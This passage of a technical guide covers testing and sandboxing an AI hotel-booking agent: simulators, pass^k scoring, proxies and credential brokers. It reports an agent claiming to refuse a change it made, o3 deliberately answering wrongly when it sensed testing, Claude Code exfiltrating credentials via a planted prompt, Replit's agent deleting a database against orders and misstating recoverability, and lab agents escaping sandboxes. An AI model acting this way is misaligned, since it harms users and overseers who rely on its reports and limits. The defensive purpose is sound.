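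The guests in test records should be fictional, with email addresses and phone numbers that the developer controls, in case the environment sends messages. The developer should also hide from the model any strings that trigger preset responses. In Emerging Travel Group's sandbox, for example, a booking whose order reference ends in `soldout` returns a sold-out error. If the model can read that reference, it may anticipate the error, and the test would then no longer measure how it handles an unexpected one.

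### Mistakes that a test environment can miss

If the assistant cancels the wrong booking through Rapid with the `standard` header, it receives the same fixed success reply as for the right one. This can hide the mistake the example hotel most wants to catch, so the developer has to compare each request with what the guest asked for. In the Mews demo hotel, where changes persist, the developer can also read both reservations afterwards to see which one the assistant cancelled.

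Reading the record back may not work in the XAP sandbox. Its retrieve operation returns the details of a sample booking, and Expedia Group says that only a few fields in the sandbox's replies vary with the request. An agent could cancel a booking, see that it still appears to exist, and cancel it again. The developer shouldn't count the second call against the agent, because it would be a sensible response to a misleading reply.

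Rapid can produce similar false alarms. Its fixed replies may contain rates or content unrelated to the requested property, and a careful agent might reasonably stop. If an agent cancels a test booking that was only on hold, Expedia reuses the itinerary number, so two separate bookings can look like duplicates.

Even an environment that stores changes may simplify the data too much. In Expedia's supply-side sandbox, every rate plan has the identifier 202323288, and each room type has the same identifier as its property. If an agent confuses two rate plans, a test there won't catch the mistake, because both plans have the same identifier. Code that sends the property's identifier instead of the room type's would also pass, but would probably fail with a real hotel.

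Fixed replies also leave out changes that can happen in live use between the agent's search and its booking, such as a price rise or another traveller taking the last room. Emerging Travel Group has two sandbox hotels whose prices rise just before booking, one by 10% and the other by 20%. Rapid has header values that simulate a changed price and a sold-out room. These are useful for checking whether the agent asks before it accepts a higher price, but the developer has to think of each case and decide when it occurs. Passing these tests doesn't show how often the agent will meet these events in live use, or what it will do when two happen together.

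To test the overbooked night from earlier, for example, the developer needs a guest's reservation in the Mews demo hotel and a booking elsewhere that fails. Emerging Travel Group's sandbox can simulate this failure, including a booking whose status is unknown for a while before it turns out to have sold out. The two environments don't share records, so the developer has to set up both and compare them afterwards. Emerging Travel Group's sandbox can't reproduce server errors during a search, or the error for a hotel that has no rates left when the agent confirms the price.

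Test environments also leave messages to guests partly untested. Even if a cancellation succeeds in testing, the live system may send the wrong email, or send it in the wrong language or to the wrong person. The developer can check a demo inbox, but that won't show whether real guests would be confused or book somewhere else. Confirmations and reminders may also come from other software that isn't connected to the demo hotel.

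A test can end before later charges are due. In one example from *Accommodation payments quick guide*, a traveller books on 18 November 2026 and pays nothing that day, then pays 200.64 on 1 December and 5.14 at check-in on 3 December. An older edition of *Demand API sandbox* said that Booking.com cancels every sandbox reservation on Mondays. If it still does, it would cancel this booking on 23 November, eight days before the main charge. An agent that told the traveller the room was free would pass a test that checked only the amount charged on the day of booking. Expedia's supply-side sandbox speeds up some time-dependent processes, which could help with such delays on the hotel's side.

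Finally, the live API may require information that the test version doesn't. Expedia Group's *Postman collections* lists variables for billing terms, payment terms, point of sale and platform that api.ean.com requires and test.ean.com does not. An integration could therefore pass every test and still have its first live request refused. A refused request makes no booking, and a live search, which also books nothing, may reveal the problem before the agent handles a guest's request. The developer has to build a simulated system to test sold-out rooms, late charges and guests' replies against a single set of records.

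## Building a simulated booking system to test the agent

For the example hotel, a simulated system would be a program on the developer's computer that stands in for both Mews and the booking API. It keeps the hotel's 120 rooms, its reservations and the hotels across town in one database, which the assistant reaches through the same tools it will use live. The developer sets every record before a test and can restore them all afterwards. The developer can also make the last room sell at a chosen moment, and nobody else with a public token can change a reservation during the test.

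A simulated booking system has no provider's request limit, so the number of tests depends mainly on what the models cost. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both the customer-service agent and the customer. Each task cost about 8.6 cents for the agent and 5.9 cents for the customer. At those prices, running 50 tests eight times each would cost about $58.

### The parts of a simulated hotel

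A developer can base the system's outline on τ-bench, the benchmark that τ²-bench extends. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach the database only through its 13 tools, six of which change data.

The simulated hotel's database needs at least rooms, rates, guests, reservations and charges. It also needs an outbox, a table that gains a row whenever the live system would send a message. Without one, the agent could email the wrong guest during a test and the database would look unchanged. The agent's most likely mistake is to confuse similar records, so the test data should include some, such as a guest with two bookings or two guests with the same surname.

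The tools should have the same names, arguments and defaults as the live ones. A simplified version of the cancel tool could look like this:

```python
def cancel_reservations(db, ReservationIds, PostCancellationFee=False,
                        SendEmail=True, Notes=""):
    bookings = db["reservations"]
    if not 1 <= len(ReservationIds) <= 1000:
        return {"error": "Between 1 and 1,000 reservations required"}
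    if any(rid not in bookings for rid in ReservationIds):
        return {"error": "Reservation not found"}
    for rid in ReservationIds:
        fee = cancellation_fee(bookings[rid], db["now"])
        bookings[rid]["State"] = "Canceled"
        bookings[rid]["Notes"] = Notes
        if PostCancellationFee and fee > 0:
            db["charges"].append((rid, fee))
        if SendEmail:
            db["outbox"].append((rid, "cancellation email"))
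    return {"ReservationIds": ReservationIds}
```

The error texts here are placeholders that the developer should replace with the live API's own. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) lists as a known flaw that its test system returned only an empty object to the agent when a call failed. An agent that gets no reason for a failure may react differently than it would to a real error message.

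The simulator should calculate availability rather than store it. The number of free rooms of a given type on a given night is the hotel's total of that type minus the uncancelled reservations for them that night, so a cancellation frees the room without further code. The simulator also needs its own clock, because cancellation fees depend on the date and, if a test used the real clock, "this Friday" would refer to a different date every week. The τ-bench airline policy, for example, sets the time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024.

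The simulator should refuse only what the live API refuses. In τ-bench, an airline customer can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. After that, an economy passenger can cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight or the passenger has travel insurance that covers the reason. The cancel tool doesn't enforce these rules, and the written policy states that the agent must check them before calling it. If the hotel's simulator blocked a cancellation that Mews would accept, the developer would see a harmless error where a real guest would have lost her room.

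Before each run, the program loads a fresh copy of the database, including the clock and the outbox. During the run, it logs the conversation and every call with its arguments and reply. Afterwards, it compares the whole database with the expected one, except for values that can differ between correct runs, such as timestamps and the wording of notes.

A run that crashes needs the same comparison. In one set of 16 runs that Khurdi recorded, nine ended in errors, and in all nine the model had already changed records it shouldn't have touched.

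### One test from starting state to verdict

Suppose the simulator's clock reads 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 February 2027. The guest has reservation R-101 for Friday night and R-102 for 15 to 22 March. Her rate allows free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival. After that, the hotel charges her for the first night, which is 180 euros. Under the hotel's written policy, the assistant must state the fee and get the guest's agreement before it cancels.

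A second language model plays the guest, following instructions that the assistant can't see. They say that the guest can't come on Friday, wants to keep her March reservation, doesn't know her reservation numbers, and will accept the fee if the assistant mentions it. The instructions must specify whether she accepts the fee because the test needs a single correct outcome. Otherwise the simulated guest might accept the fee in one run and refuse it in the next, and the final databases would differ even if the assistant made no mistakes.

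The table shows the expected result and three invented runs.

| Record | Start | Expected | Correct run | Wrong booking | Missing fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-101, Friday | Confirmed | Canceled | Canceled | Confirmed | Canceled |
| R-102, March | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Canceled | Confirmed |
| Fee charged | None | 180 euros | 180 euros | None | None |
| Outbox | Empty | Email about R-101 | Email about R-101 | Email about R-102 | Email about R-101 |
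| Verdict | | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

In all three runs, the assistant ends by telling the guest that it has cancelled the Friday booking and that she owes 180 euros. Someone who read only the conversation would pass all three. The database shows that in one run the assistant cancelled the March booking instead, and in another it cancelled the Friday booking without charging the fee. The call log shows that a wrong identifier caused the first error and a missing `PostCancellationFee` field caused the second.

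Khurdi recorded cases of agents misreporting what they had done. In one test, the agent was supposed to stop before making a change that needed a board's approval. In 12 of 16 runs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made the change and said that it had refused. The other models Khurdi examined rarely or never did this, so the false refusals may be particular to one family of models. But a grader who relied on the transcript would have marked those 12 runs as safe.

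The comparison has to cover the whole database, not only the records the task is about. On the same test, three other models made unauthorised changes in 20 runs. The test system's original checks passed 18 of those runs because they didn't cover the fields that were changed. A hotel that checked only whether R-101 was cancelled would also pass a run that cancelled both bookings. Khurdi's paper is a single-author preprint, and its office-software tasks were designed to make damage frequent, so its rates don't apply to hotels, but the need to compare the whole database still does.

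The developer should also count the changed records. In one of Khurdi's runs, a model reassigned 189 customer cases that it should not have changed. The run still got the lowest severity rating because the rating depends on the kind of change, not the number of records changed.

A run can end with the correct database and still be unacceptable, for example if the assistant cancelled a booking before asking the guest. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their database check misses this kind of violation. The hotel's developer can catch it by checking the log to confirm that the guest agreed before the cancel call.

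### Fixed replies, a program or a second model

The simplest stand-in returns the same reply to every call. It takes minutes to write and is good enough for testing the developer's own code, such as its handling of a declined card. But like Expedia's fixed success reply, it can't distinguish the Friday booking from the March one.

A stateful program, like the one above, remembers what each call changed, so a later look-up shows the cancellation. It takes longer to write, though language models can write much of it. Barres and colleagues had models draft the specification, tools, database and unit tests for a simulated phone company, then corrected the code by hand until it passed the tests. Any mistakes the models make are in the code, where a person can find and fix them before testing the agent.

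In the third design, a second language model makes up the replies while the test is running. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, is an early example. Yao and colleagues describe its purpose as exposing the safety risks that arise when agents use tools incorrectly. Nobody has to program the tools, so a developer can quickly try an agent on many of them. However, ToolEmu gives the agent all of the user's information in one instruction at the start, so it doesn't test whether the agent asks a guest which booking she means.

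The emulating model also has no database behind its replies, so it might report R-101 as cancelled and then list it as confirmed ten calls later. Without a final database state to check, a person or another model has to judge the run from its transcript. Someone also has to check whether each failure could happen with the real API. Otherwise, the developer may spend days fixing how the assistant responds to a reply that the Mews API would never return.

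*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its benchmark for coding agents with ToolEmu on this point. The benchmark executes the agent's commands in a fresh container for every run and judges the resulting changes. Booking tests need the same kind of evidence. An emulated tool can still help a developer think of failures early on, but a stateful program should provide the verdict on the guest's March reservation.

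### Choosing the faults

Fault injection means making part of a system fail on purpose to see how the rest responds. Emerging Travel Group's sandbox is a good source of ideas because it simulates problems that occur in the booking trade. These include bookings whose status is unknown for a while before they turn out to be sold out or confirmed, and an order that the customer can't cancel.

The hotel's simulator should include both outcomes of that unknown status. The assistant receives no confirmation in either test, but in the first the overflow booking went through, and in the second it failed because there was no room. If the assistant immediately books another hotel, the guest ends up with two rooms in the first test and one in the second. A test set with only the sold-out version would reward an assistant for always rebooking.

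The developer can add other faults, such as a server error during a search, or a receptionist's edit to the reservation after the assistant has read it but before the assistant sends its own change. It's better to tie each fault to an event, such as the assistant's second search, than to a random time, because the developer can then repeat a failed test under the same conditions. Developers can also plant hostile instructions in the records, as the benchmark AgentDojo does.

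*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents with repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults in four simulated settings, including travel booking. Performance fell more under faults than under rewording, and single-run scores overestimated reliability by 20 to 40%. According to Khurdi, the benchmark checks the database only to see whether the agent reached its goal, so these figures don't include damage to other records.

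### Why an agent that usually passes can still be unreliable

In τ-bench, a run passes only if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as a refund amount. The airline tasks in τ²-bench use the same two conditions (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the agent's instructions, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. In more than half of the 36 shop-task failures they studied, the model used wrong arguments or gave wrong information, though it had usually chosen the right kind of tool. An agent makes the same type of mistake when it cancels the March booking instead of Friday's.

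Customer service also has to work consistently, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent passes the same task in all k attempts, averaged over all tasks. If an agent passes c of n runs on a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one pass in k attempts. It suits programming, where a programmer can discard bad drafts, but not hotel bookings, where a later success doesn't undo earlier wrong cancellations.

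Suppose the assistant passes one test in all eight runs and another in six of eight. The second test's estimate is 6/8 (75%) for k = 1, 15/28 (about 54%) for k = 2, and 15/70 (about 21%) for k = 4. For k = 8 it is zero, since two of the eight runs failed. Averaged with the perfect test, the overall score falls from 87.5% to 77%, 61% and 50%.

The score falls with more runs because each run is another chance to fail, but it can't drop below the share of tests that the agent never fails. How quickly it falls therefore gives some idea of how the failures are spread across tests. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure was about 25%, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. This is a reason for a hotel to look at the results of each test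 separately.

Pass^k counts all failures equally. An assistant that wrongly refuses to cancel Friday's bookings gets the same score as one that wrongly cancels March's bookings, so the developer should report harmful changes separately.

### Scores on the airline tasks, and errors in the tests

In 2024, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, passed 35.2% of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, passed 54.0% in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). GPT-4.1 scored 16.0% on that leaderboard but 56% on the revised airline tasks Barres and colleagues used. The two evaluations used different tasks and different programs around the model. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would do in a hotel's own software.

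Many of the original tasks were also faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. *ReIn* (2026) describes filtering faulty annotations out of τ-bench before using it.

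Kirgis and colleagues used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The average on the faulty tasks was therefore only about 1.6%, so those tasks mostly measured nothing about the agents. Even on the sound tasks, the average agent was far from consistent, though newer models may do better.

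The search for errors began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable models did worse. This is a sensible way to find tests that fail correct runs, but is less likely to find tests that pass incorrect ones. A hotel developer should therefore also read the logs of some runs that passed, particularly on tests that every model passes.

The simulated customer can also spoil a test. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found that the model playing the customer made mistakes in 47. In 13 of those, the mistake made the task impossible. At that rate, even a perfect agent would pass 87% of single runs. If the mistakes were independent from run to run, its pass^5 would be 0.87⁵, or about 50%.

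These errors were rarer in the simulated phone company, where the customer also had tools, such as checking the phone's signal or turning off airplane mode. The customer made mistakes in 16% of those conversations, and 6% had a mistake that made the task impossible. Barres and colleagues credit the tools, which tie what the customer says to the state of the phone. They hadn't tried giving the airline customer tools. A hotel could give its simulated guest an inbox with her booking confirmations, so that the model playing her can look up her dates instead of inventing them.

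### From simulated guests to real ones

A simulator contains only what its developer knows about the live system. If the developer had believed the old documentation for Mews's `CheckOverbooking` setting, the simulator would have blocked overbookings that Mews allowed, and the assistant would have passed the test. The developer can find such differences by sending the same calls to the simulator and to a Mews demo hotel, then comparing the replies and the resulting records. This comparison can't cover anything the demo hotel leaves out. The developer should repeat it when Mews's changelog lists a relevant change.

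Real guests also behave differently from simulated ones. Some will argue about a fee until the assistant gives in. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give an improper credit, refund or upgrade. A hotel where guests often haggle would get very different results from the two models, and the overall score would not show this.

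Developers can make the simulated guests more varied. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that gives customers different personalities and includes 60 airline tasks. In the phone-company tests, agents tended to do better with a patient office administrator than with an anxious retired librarian. Still, both characters were based on a developer's idea of what customers are like.

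Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. In a case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too high a score would count against it.

The overall pass rate also depends on the mix of tests. If failed overflow bookings make up half of the hotel's tests but only 1% of the assistant's real work, the pass rate is a poor estimate of how often the assistant will make mistakes with guests. The hotel could build a more representative set from its past messages, with names and contact details replaced, and load the simulator with the reservations as they stood when each message arrived. The staff's actions at the time can serve as a first draft of the expected result, but someone has to check them against the policy because staff also make mistakes and exceptions.

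## Isolating the agent's code, network access and credentials

When the example assistant goes live, its calls go to Mews and the booking API instead of the simulator. A container can restrict the assistant's software to those two systems, but it can't check whether a cancellation is correct. The developer can also store the keys to both systems where neither the model nor any code it writes can read them.

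The container adds more protection when the agent runs code. The example assistant only calls fixed tools. A hostile message could make the assistant cancel the wrong booking, but not install software or read the server's files unless a tool allowed that, by design or through a bug. A coding agent gains much more from a container because it runs commands that the model has just written. For a booking agent with a few fixed tools, an ordinary hardened container is enough, and the operator's time is better spent on network rules and keys.

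Many agent sessions never need to run code. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first started a container for every session. After Anthropic began starting containers only on demand, the median wait for a response to begin fell by roughly 60%.

The hotel might still add code execution later. Suppose a wedding planner sends a spreadsheet of 30 guests and the assistant writes a short program to read it. That program doesn't need access to Mews, so the developer can run it in a sandbox with no network and have the assistant enter the names it produces through its usual tools. OpenAI gives a similar example in its documentation, in which an agent adds up a column of numbers in a sandbox with network access disabled.

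### Containers, gVisor, WebAssembly and small virtual machines

The main isolation methods differ in what separates the isolated code from the host computer's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls files, memory and the network. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls.

A container has its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself. A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own complete kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) puts WebAssembly in a separate class because its boundary is inside a language runtime. The runtime executes portable compiled code, which can use only the outside functions that the developer passes in.

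| Method | What it separates | Cost | When a booking agent needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, processes and network, on a shared kernel | Low | Fixed tools whose code the operator trusts |
| gVisor | Most system calls from the host's kernel | Almost nothing for pure computation; simple system calls about twice as slow; heavy opening and closing of files up to 10 to 200 times slower | Code written by the model, or unfamiliar tools |
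| WebAssembly | One program's memory and functions from the software that runs it | The developer must compile the program for it, and some libraries won't work | A small function from a third party, such as a file converter |
| Small virtual machine | The whole kernel | Under 125 milliseconds to start and under 5 MiB of extra memory for Firecracker, one such system; more work to maintain | Code written by the model for several customers on one machine |

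The figures for gVisor and Firecracker come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*. The guide warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the software that runs them and imitates their hardware. The slowdown from gVisor would hardly matter for the example hotel, because the assistant spends most of its time waiting for the model and for Mews, and it opens few files.

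The same guide includes a hardened container configuration that would suit the assistant. The container has a read-only file system, an unprivileged user, limits on memory and the number of processes, and no direct network connection.

Strong isolation can also hide problems from the operator. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, their security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside its virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, administrators can export event logs afterwards, but can't use them for live monitoring. The hotel should therefore log the assistant's calls outside its container.

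There is little public evidence of how well people use these methods. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, mostly through his own professional and university contacts, and fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. He treats the result as anecdotal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. A hotel would make a similar mistake if it put its network rules inside the agent program, where a fault could switch them off.

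### Controlling outgoing connections

The safest starting point is to block every outgoing connection. In Anthropic's sample configuration, the only way out of the container is a local channel to a proxy, a program on the host that receives each request and either forwards or blocks it.

The block also stops requests from software that ignores the proxy. For example, the `fetch` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores proxy settings by default. If the container also had ordinary network access, a `fetch` request would bypass the proxy and could go anywhere. Because the container has no other route to the network, the request fails and the developer sees an error. The arrangement fails closed, like the separate test addresses described earlier.

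Next, the operator lists the hosts the assistant needs: the model provider, api.mews.com and the booking API. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes accept up to 100 exact host names, and each subdomain or redirect destination needs its own entry. They don't accept paths (the parts of a web address after the host name), so allowing api.mews.com allows every operation that the assistant's Mews tokens permit, which may include card charges. Guests' data can also leak through an allowed host, as data did in one of Anthropic's own products.

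A stricter proxy checks each request's path and HTTP method, which specifies the type of request. Because the connection is encrypted, this proxy has to decrypt each request, inspect it and re-encrypt it, so the agent's container has to trust the proxy's certificate. NVIDIA describes a sandbox that can limit each program to certain methods and paths on an approved host.

The Mews Connector API uses POST for every operation, whereas many web APIs use GET for look-ups and POST or DELETE for changes. A rule against POST would therefore block look-ups along with cancellations. Each operation has its own path, so the hotel can instead allow the paths for finding, updating and cancelling reservations and refuse those for refunds, identity documents and room keys.

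A proxy with such rules is already a simple gateway. But it would allow a call that cancels 1,000 reservations, because the list of reservations is in the request body, which needs separate checks.

The hotel should use an established proxy rather than write its own. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools in its products held up, while a proxy it built failed. Anthropic's deployment guide suggests several existing proxies, including Envoy and Squid.

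### Keeping keys away from the model

A model can reveal any secret it can read. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped it.

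The assistant should therefore never have the Mews tokens in its instructions, files or environment variables, which are settings that any code in the container can read. A credential broker, a separate program outside the isolated area, holds them instead. For the guest's cancellation, it works like this:

1. The model writes the reservation's identifier and the other arguments.
2. The agent program sends them to the broker with a session token that works only there.
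3. The broker checks that the assistant may use the cancel operation, adds the Mews tokens and sends the request.
4. The reply goes back through the broker to the model, without the tokens.

Anthropic's Managed Agents service uses this arrangement for MCP tools. A proxy receives a session token, fetches the real credential from a vault (a protected store for secrets) and makes the call. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* calls this the service's strongest security property.

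Another approach, described in OpenAI's *Shell*, has the model write a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, which separate software replaces with the real key only for approved destinations. This feature is for keys in a request's authorization header, but Mews expects its tokens in the body, so a hotel can't assume that it will work. A simpler option is a small tool service that acts as the broker and builds the whole Mews request. Because the service makes the encrypted connection itself, nothing has to decrypt the traffic on the way.

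Hiding tokens from an agent doesn't limit what it can do with them. The broker would add the same tokens to a request to cancel the guest's March booking. So the assistant also needs tokens that are valid only for one property and the operations it uses. If a hotel group used one token for ten properties, a request with the wrong identifier could cancel a stay in another town.

Mews manages permissions separately for each integration, so the hotel can request access to reservations but not to payments or identity documents. If a provider's permissions are broader than the assistant needs, the broker can refuse the extra operations. Giving the assistant its own token also lets the hotel revoke that token without disconnecting the channel manager.

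PocketOS made the mistake of relying on a token's intended use, so the operator should check what a token actually permits. The hotel can send the broker a forbidden request for a demo hotel and confirm that the broker refuses it. The hotel should also get a list of the live token's permissions from Mews, because the demo token's permissions may differ.

Anthropic considers narrow permissions insufficient on their own, because they rely on an assumption about what the model can't do with a limited token. This worry is reasonable for a hotel, where an agent whose token only lets it edit reservations could still move every guest to the wrong week.

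### Card numbers and payment tokens

A payment company can replace a card number with a token, an identifier that only its own systems can turn back into the number. A thief who finds the token in a log normally can't use it to pay at another shop. Mews's charge operation identifies the card by such an identifier, so an agent can charge a guest without seeing the card number.

The agent can still charge too much, because the reference works for a charge of 1,900 euros as well as for one of 190. The example assistant cancels and changes bookings, and the PMS can apply a cancellation fee as part of the cancel call, so the hotel should leave the separate charge operation off the assistant's list.

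Overflow bookings are harder because a tool such as Bundleport's needs payment details to confirm a room. If the hotel is paying for the displaced guest, the tool service can fill in the hotel's card details after the model has chosen the room. A virtual card with a spending limit is better, because the card issuer would refuse a booking far above the expected price even if the hotel's software let it through.

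Some guests will type a card number into a message anyway, and unless it is masked, it will reach the model provider and the hotel's logs. Card numbers have a recognisable length and a check digit, so the messaging software can find and mask most of them before passing the text on.

### The layout for the example hotel

The hotel would run four separate parts, each in its own container:

| Part | What it can connect to | Secrets it holds |
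|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The model provider, the hotel's messaging software and the two tool services | The keys for the model and the messaging software, and a session token for each tool service |
| Mews tool service | The approved paths at api.mews.com | Mews tokens for this hotel only |
| Booking tool service | The booking API | The booking key and the hotel's virtual card |
| Code sandbox, if the hotel adds one | Nothing | None |

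The agent program receives a message and sends the model's chosen call to one of the tool services. Each service connects to only one outside system. It adds its own key, contacts that system and records the call in a log that the agent program can't edit.

If a hostile message takes control of the model, the attacker can request any operation on the assistant's list, including a wrong cancellation, but can't read the Mews tokens or charge a stored card. If an attacker takes over the agent program itself, the session tokens are exposed, but they work only with the tool services, and the hotel can revoke them. An attacker who takes over the Mews tool service gets the Mews tokens, so that service's code should be short and easy to review, and the service should never run code written by a model.

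### Third-party MCP servers as untrusted code

A third-party MCP server may describe its tools wrongly and may also need the hotel's API credentials. The Mews tool on Glama, for example, needs the hotel's Mews tokens, so whoever controls the tool's code can do anything those tokens permit.

If the hotel runs the server itself, it can read the code, stay on one version and let the container connect only to api.mews.com. A remote server's behaviour can change after the hotel approves it. Anthropic advises customers to treat any server outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and to try it on fake data first. A Mews demo hotel would be a good place to do this.

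An MCP server may also run outside the sandbox that the operator expects to contain it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that remote MCP connections start from OpenAI's service, so blocks in the customer's environment don't apply to them. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer because some needed to reach other programs there. Anthropic leaves the choice of servers to administrators. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes can run a local MCP server inside the sandbox, but only with unrestricted outgoing network access.

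In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) try to describe and confine what an agent's tools do. Their analysis software reads a tool's source code and lists every kind of effect the tool could have, such as writing files or sending data over the network. They call this list a synopsis. The tool's developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox that accepts different rules for each call. The analysis software checks that no operation lacks a wrapper and that the tool can't change the rules. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's policy, then either refuses the call or sends it with suitable rules.

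Adam and colleagues tested this on three programming scenarios, each with an acceptable and a harmful version. In one, a file-writing tool also sent usage statistics to an outside address, which its description didn't mention.

| Protection | Acceptable versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
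| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a small sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The result is promising but preliminary. The researchers designed the scenarios themselves, replayed recorded sessions instead of running live agents, and assumed that a correct policy was available for each call. Their prototype works only for tools written in the programming language Rust, and developers have to change their code to use it. A full version would also need proof that the server is running the code that the software analysed.

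For a hotel, the most important limitation is that the prototype restricts network access by domain. A look-up and a cancellation both send data to api.mews.com, so the prototype would treat them alike. It could stop a booking tool from secretly sending guests' names to an analytics company, but not from cancelling the wrong reservation. Adam and colleagues suggest that web APIs could have descriptions similar to their synopses. Until such descriptions exist, the hotel needs its own list of what each API call changes.

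### What the main vendors supply in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer ready-made sandboxes. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced built-in sandbox execution on 15 April. Anthropic runs sandboxes for Managed Agents customers and also lets them use their own infrastructure. The second option was in public beta when VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* appeared.

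The network defaults differ, even within one company. The table combines OpenAI's documentation with Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*.

| Environment | Outgoing access unless the customer changes it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted sandbox for agents | Open |
| OpenAI's hosted shell | Blocked |
| Anthropic environment created through the API | Open |
| Anthropic sandbox created through Claude Studio | Limited |

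In two of the four cases, the sandbox has internet access. Anthropic recommends the limited setting unless the agent must reach sites that the customer can't list in advance. The example hotel can list every host its agent must reach, so it has no reason to use open access.

Both companies also store credentials outside the sandbox. OpenAI uses a network proxy that replaces a placeholder with the secret in requests to approved hosts. With Anthropic's vaults, the customer registers each key together with the domains it is for, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. Docker's *Secrets* describes a similar separation for agents in Docker's sandboxes. These features protect a secret only if the customer uses them. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read any secret the customer puts directly in the environment.

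The customer, here the hotel, is responsible for the rest. It has to choose the allowed hosts and MCP servers, and if it hosts the sandbox itself, it also has to isolate the machine. It has to settle the booking token's permissions with Mews, which issues the token. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* suggests keeping audit logs and human review outside the sandbox as well, but the hotel has to decide which calls need review.

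### When the boundary was missing or misconfigured

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

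Lemkin had ordered the agent to stop, but it still had access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun separating development databases from production ones automatically. He also said it was working on staging environments and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change code. Separate databases would have kept Lemkin's live records out of the agent's reach while he was building. For the same reason, the example hotel's developer shouldn't keep live Mews tokens on the machine used to build and test the assistant.

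Even specialists can get containment wrong. In 2026, several AI laboratories ran tests that they believed were contained but that reached real organisations. Prasakis cites OpenAI, whose agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

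Those tests measured skill at hacking, so they are weak evidence of how a booking assistant would behave. But a hotel can misconfigure a network just as easily, and the assistant wouldn't need any hacking skill to cancel a real booking if a test could reach the live system. Before each test run, a short program in the agent's container can check that the live address is out of reach:

```python
import socket

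try:
    socket.create_connection(("api.mews.com", 443), timeout=5).close()
except OSError:
    pass    # no direct connection, as intended
else:
    raise SystemExit("Live system reachable: stopping")
```

The program opens a connection without sending a request, so it can't change a reservation even if the block has failed. The developer should run the same check from the tool services' containers. The developer should also try to reach api.mews.com through the proxy, because a wrong entry in the proxy's list could let test calls through even when the direct route is blocked.

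## Harmful instructions and data leaks through permitted calls

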